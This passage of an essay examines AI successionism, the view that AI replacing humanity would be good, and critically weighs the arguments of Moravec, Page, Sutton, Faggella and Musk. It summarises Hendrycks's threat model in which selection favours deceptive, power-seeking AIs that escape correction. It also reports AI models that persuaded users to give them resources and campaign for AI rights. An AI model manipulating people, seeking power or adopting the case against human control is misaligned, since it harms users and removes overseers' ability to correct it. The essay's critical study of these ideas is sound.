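AI successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be good or right, not merely likely. In Campbell's story, Roal reaches that verdict only after the fact, about an end that no human chose and that the machines tried to prevent. Real successionists recommend or accept a handover that people could still refuse. Their case has to meet a higher standard than Roal's because they may help to cause a catastrophe if they are wrong, whereas his error would mean that two survivors had taken comfort in a bad argument.

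### The advocates and their premises

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early case in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that human culture was taking over from genes as the vehicle of evolution, and that intelligent machines would complete the change. Humans would live off the machines' work for a while and then fade away. His argument includes Roal's premises about speed and dependence, though he does not call humans parasites. In a later book he advised people to bow out once they could no longer contribute, turning Roal's last premise into a recommendation.

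Moravec also claimed kinship with the machines, calling them "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, quotes the passage in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025. Roal comes close to this only in his milder words about the children of men. The comparison with a family is limited because parents, though they expect their children to outlive them, do not usually expect them to be the last children anyone has.

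Most of what the public knows about Google co-founder Larry Page's views comes from an opponent, Elon Musk. Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI on 28 April 2026, the day Roytburg (2026) published *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page supposedly answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". The story also helped Musk in court, since he presented the quarrel as the reason OpenAI exists.

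The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue in 2015, gave a milder account in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He wrote that Page considered digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page expected a good outcome if people let digital minds be free, and thought life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. That last point applies Roal's premise about human fragility on a larger scale. Neither account has Page saying that humans are parasites or would be in the way. Tegmark does confirm that Page made the charge of speciesism, which Roal never makes.

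The Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority runs the world, so nobody can halt the research; that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; that they will not stop at the human level; and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to AI-enhanced humans, is inevitable.

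Like Roal, Sutton sees a sequence in which life had to come first. The universe produced stars, then living things that copy themselves without knowing how, and now life is producing beings by design. Sutton thinks people should be proud of their part in this. But his four steps support only a prediction, and an uncertain one, because intelligence does not always win. Campbell's Outsiders nearly defeat a more intelligent side. Sutton also objects to controlling AI, which he compares with children who "grow into their own beings", but in Campbell's story the white globe fires on F-2 as soon as it becomes its own being.

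Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done most to say what a successor should be like. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, sums up his position as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once believed something similar and now rejects it. Roal shares both this sense of duty and Faggella's low opinion of humans, whom Faggella has called "dumb apes". Faggella adds that the successor must be worthy, meaning a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. His two main conditions are that it be conscious and that it keep developing new powers of its own.

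These conditions would exclude an efficient machine with no inner life, but Roal's argument would not. They might still admit the white globe, which thinks, calls itself "I" and has plans. A machine could be conscious and grow without having the golden sphere's gratitude and restraint. There is also no agreed test for machine consciousness, so people could hand over the world and never learn whether their successors met the first condition.

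Musk's position has shifted. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that in August 2014 he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought it increasingly probable that they were. A bootloader is a small program that prepares a computer for its main software and then stops running. In April 2025 Musk repeated the idea without expressing that hope. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that propagating superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

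The philosopher Émile Torres collected reactions to this post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took Musk to be "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI also read it as a claim about a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) more cautiously described it as an old warning recast as a possible success. That reading is better, because the post gives humanity a task, as Roal does, but leaves open what should happen to people once they finish it.

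Musk said more in an interview for the magazine Tablet, released on 1 December 2026. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, he still thinks humans may be only the boot program, but he sides with "team human". In 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), his reason is that although people may be like a tribe of chimpanzees compared with the machines, civilisation needs them as a safety net, because they have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. This reverses Roal's premise about fragility. In Campbell's story the machines are the safe backup because the weapon kills only living things, but humans would be the backup if all the machines shared a fault.

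### Who holds the view

Sigal Samuel reported on the movement in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, published in Vox on 28 May 2026. The article opens at an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor", which Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

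He concedes with his joke that the opinion is unusual. Samuel nevertheless describes a subculture that is growing in importance, and argues for a new humanism to oppose it. On The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, she and the host Sean Illing discussed how it draws on religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. The writer David A. Price had earlier called some of the industry's leading figures "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay, which Landymore summarised in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. These reports about particular people and gatherings show that some people close to the industry hold the view, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

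Resignation may be more common than enthusiasm. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he feared extinction more and saw no other option after superintelligence. During three weeks in San Francisco, she learned that many people there regard such rule as one of the better outcomes. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, uses "handoverism", a newer word, for the idea that humanity will, or should, give up control gently and by choice. This definition covers both the prediction that a handover will happen and the view that it should. Teslo's lab employee expects the handover but regrets it, so he is not a successionist.

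Some of the people Teslo met expect AI to begin designing itself within months. In Campbell's story, F-1 builds a better machine in minutes. Anthropic, by contrast, estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026), and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes.

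### Evolution as a guide to what is good

Roal trusts Nature to have arranged things for the best. The closest modern equivalent is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In one of its founding texts, a writer using the name Beff Jezos claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to entropy. The movement aims to help this along. Even if the physics were right, it would only show which futures are probable, and people would still need a separate reason to want them.

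In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives reasons to think the future will probably be bad. He starts from the conditions for natural selection, which are that there is variation, that variants persist or are copied, and that some do better than others. He expects AI systems to meet all three, because companies will adapt many systems to many uses and copy the ones that succeed.

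Hendrycks then argues that competition will favor AIs with looser rules. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and a competitor tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second system can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal, so it will tend to outperform the first, and companies that insist on stricter rules will lose business. Hendrycks thinks that deception and the pursuit of power will spread for the same reason, until the most influential AIs are selfish ones with no motive to cooperate with humans.

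Roal treats the speed of machine evolution as a merit, but Hendrycks thinks it makes matters worse, because many generations of AI could pass in minutes and the systems could drift from their designers' intentions before anyone could correct them. The white globe is the kind of machine he warns about, and evolution does not guarantee that a machine like F-2 will exist to stop it.

A defender of succession can reply that people will design AI deliberately instead of leaving it to selection. Hendrycks considers this possibility by imagining a lab called OpenMind that discovers how to build human-level AI, makes it altruistic and sells it cheaply enough that nobody develops a rival. He finds the story very unlikely because real labs compete. But he does not think selection is irresistible, since he also proposes remedies, including careful design of AI motives and institutions that reward cooperation.

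If, as this reply implies, people must protect the successor from evolution to make it good, then evolution can't be what makes it good. The successionist's case must then rest on the successor's character, as much of Faggella's does. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, another LessWrong essay, accepts this. The commenter agrees that maximising entropy or some formal measure of intelligence is a poor goal, but can imagine people one day preferring a successor because it is compassionate and intelligent. The commenter thinks replacing everyone with copies of a present-day model would be crazy, since the resulting system could not sustain itself.

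### Speciesism and loyalty to one's own kind

Musk says he told Page the idea was insane. The British philosopher Bernard Williams had offered a fuller defence of human loyalty in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us. He thought that a person who weighed their case impartially and then helped them would have misunderstood something about ethics. He argued that people value things from a human point of view and need no further argument to take the human side.

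Critics of this defence point out that people have used loyalty to their own group to excuse slavery and conquest. They have a point against anyone who says AIs could never matter morally. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but also thinks flat denials of AI moral status are unsound and expects them to fail once AIs speak up for themselves.

But the charge of speciesism does not by itself support Page's reported answer. The philosophers who popularized the word wanted people to give equal weight to equal interests, whatever the species. On that principle, the death of eight billion people is at least as bad as the destruction of eight billion comparable machines, and the machines' survival does not make it acceptable. Page would also have to assume that machine lives are worth far more than human lives, or that one set of lives can substitute for another.

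Faggella makes the first addition when he describes a successor "above man as man is above rodents". But most people who think humans are above rodents would not want every mouse on Earth to die. A large difference in value might justify giving the successor priority when interests conflict, but it does not make the extinction of the less valuable species an improvement.

Kulveit also argues that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so advocates could bring about humanity's replacement only by force or trickery. He adds that humanity is far from the limits of its potential, and that a wiser humanity might someday choose some kind of handover after long reflection. He suspects successionists of defending this modest possibility and then treating it as support for whatever AI the current race to build it produces. Even an AI that persuaded everyone to accept it as a successor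 might only be good at persuasion. He notes that some versions of ChatGPT-4o have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights.

### Successionism as relief

Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Others grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or find it painful to imagine a future without anything of value. They may also have learned to trust technological progress, and want to be on the winning side. Successionism removes all these tensions by presenting the catastrophe as an achievement and the people who build AI as heroes. Kulveit expects cultural evolution to produce such ideas by recombining old ones, including Moravec's comparison of machines to children.

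This describes Roal's situation well, since he gives his verdict to a grieving friend who doubts that survival is worth it. But a belief held for comfort can still be true, so his premises need a separate answer.

One commenter made this complaint about the essay itself, and said it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The same method would work on people who worry about AI, who may also enjoy seeing themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of doom and had made notes on them. He also conceded that several examples would have been better than one. The objection is fair, though he lists counter-arguments in an appendix, and they are stronger than his psychological explanation.

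### What the label leaves out

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects to the term for a different reason. It leaves out people who want humans to turn into something else by uploading their minds or merging with AI, and covers only those who want independent machines to displace us. Torres thinks the omitted group is large in Silicon Valley and would end the biological species just as surely. Bernal's mechanised humans and Campbell's independent machines differed in the same way around 1930.

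Torres's evidence for what the second group wants is uneven. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of merging with machines. But on 1 May 2026 he wrote that his company wants tools for people and "not entities to replace them", as Torres reported in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity overcome its physical limits, though with risks. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that biological humans should die out.

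Filling the gap requires a prediction. Torres finds it totally implausible that ordinary humans and posthumans will live side by side, as some people hope, because humans would be useless to their successors and would use up resources. Torres therefore expects posthumans to reason as Roal does in his last premise, and is horrified. The prediction depends on what the successors care about. In Campbell's story, the golden sphere sends the Outsiders home even though it has no use for them.

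### Campbell and the later advocates

No documented link connects "The Last Evolution" to any of these advocates. Their ideas resemble Campbell's, particularly Moravec's faith in speed and Faggella's idea of a duty to step aside, but the resemblance does not show influence. Each writer could have reached these ideas independently from the theory of evolution, as Butler did in 1863.

Musk comes closest to a connection with Campbell, but through Asimov's *Foundation* rather than "The Last Evolution." He told Tablet that he read science fiction constantly as a boy, and credited Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* with his belief that people should expand consciousness. He also put a copy of *Foundation*, stored on glass, in the car he sent into orbit around the sun. Campbell published the original *Foundation* stories in Astounding, so his work as an editor did reach Musk.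 But *Foundation* is about humans preserving their knowledge through a dark age, which is nearly the opposite of Roal's message.

Near the end of the interview, Musk told an old joke from AI circles in which researchers keep building stronger systems and asking each one whether there is a God, until one answers that there is now. This is the plot of "Answer", a very short story by the American writer Fredric Brown, published in 1954. Evidently a science fiction idea can circulate among AI researchers for decades without its author's name. Roal's argument may have spread the same way, but no evidence shows that it did.
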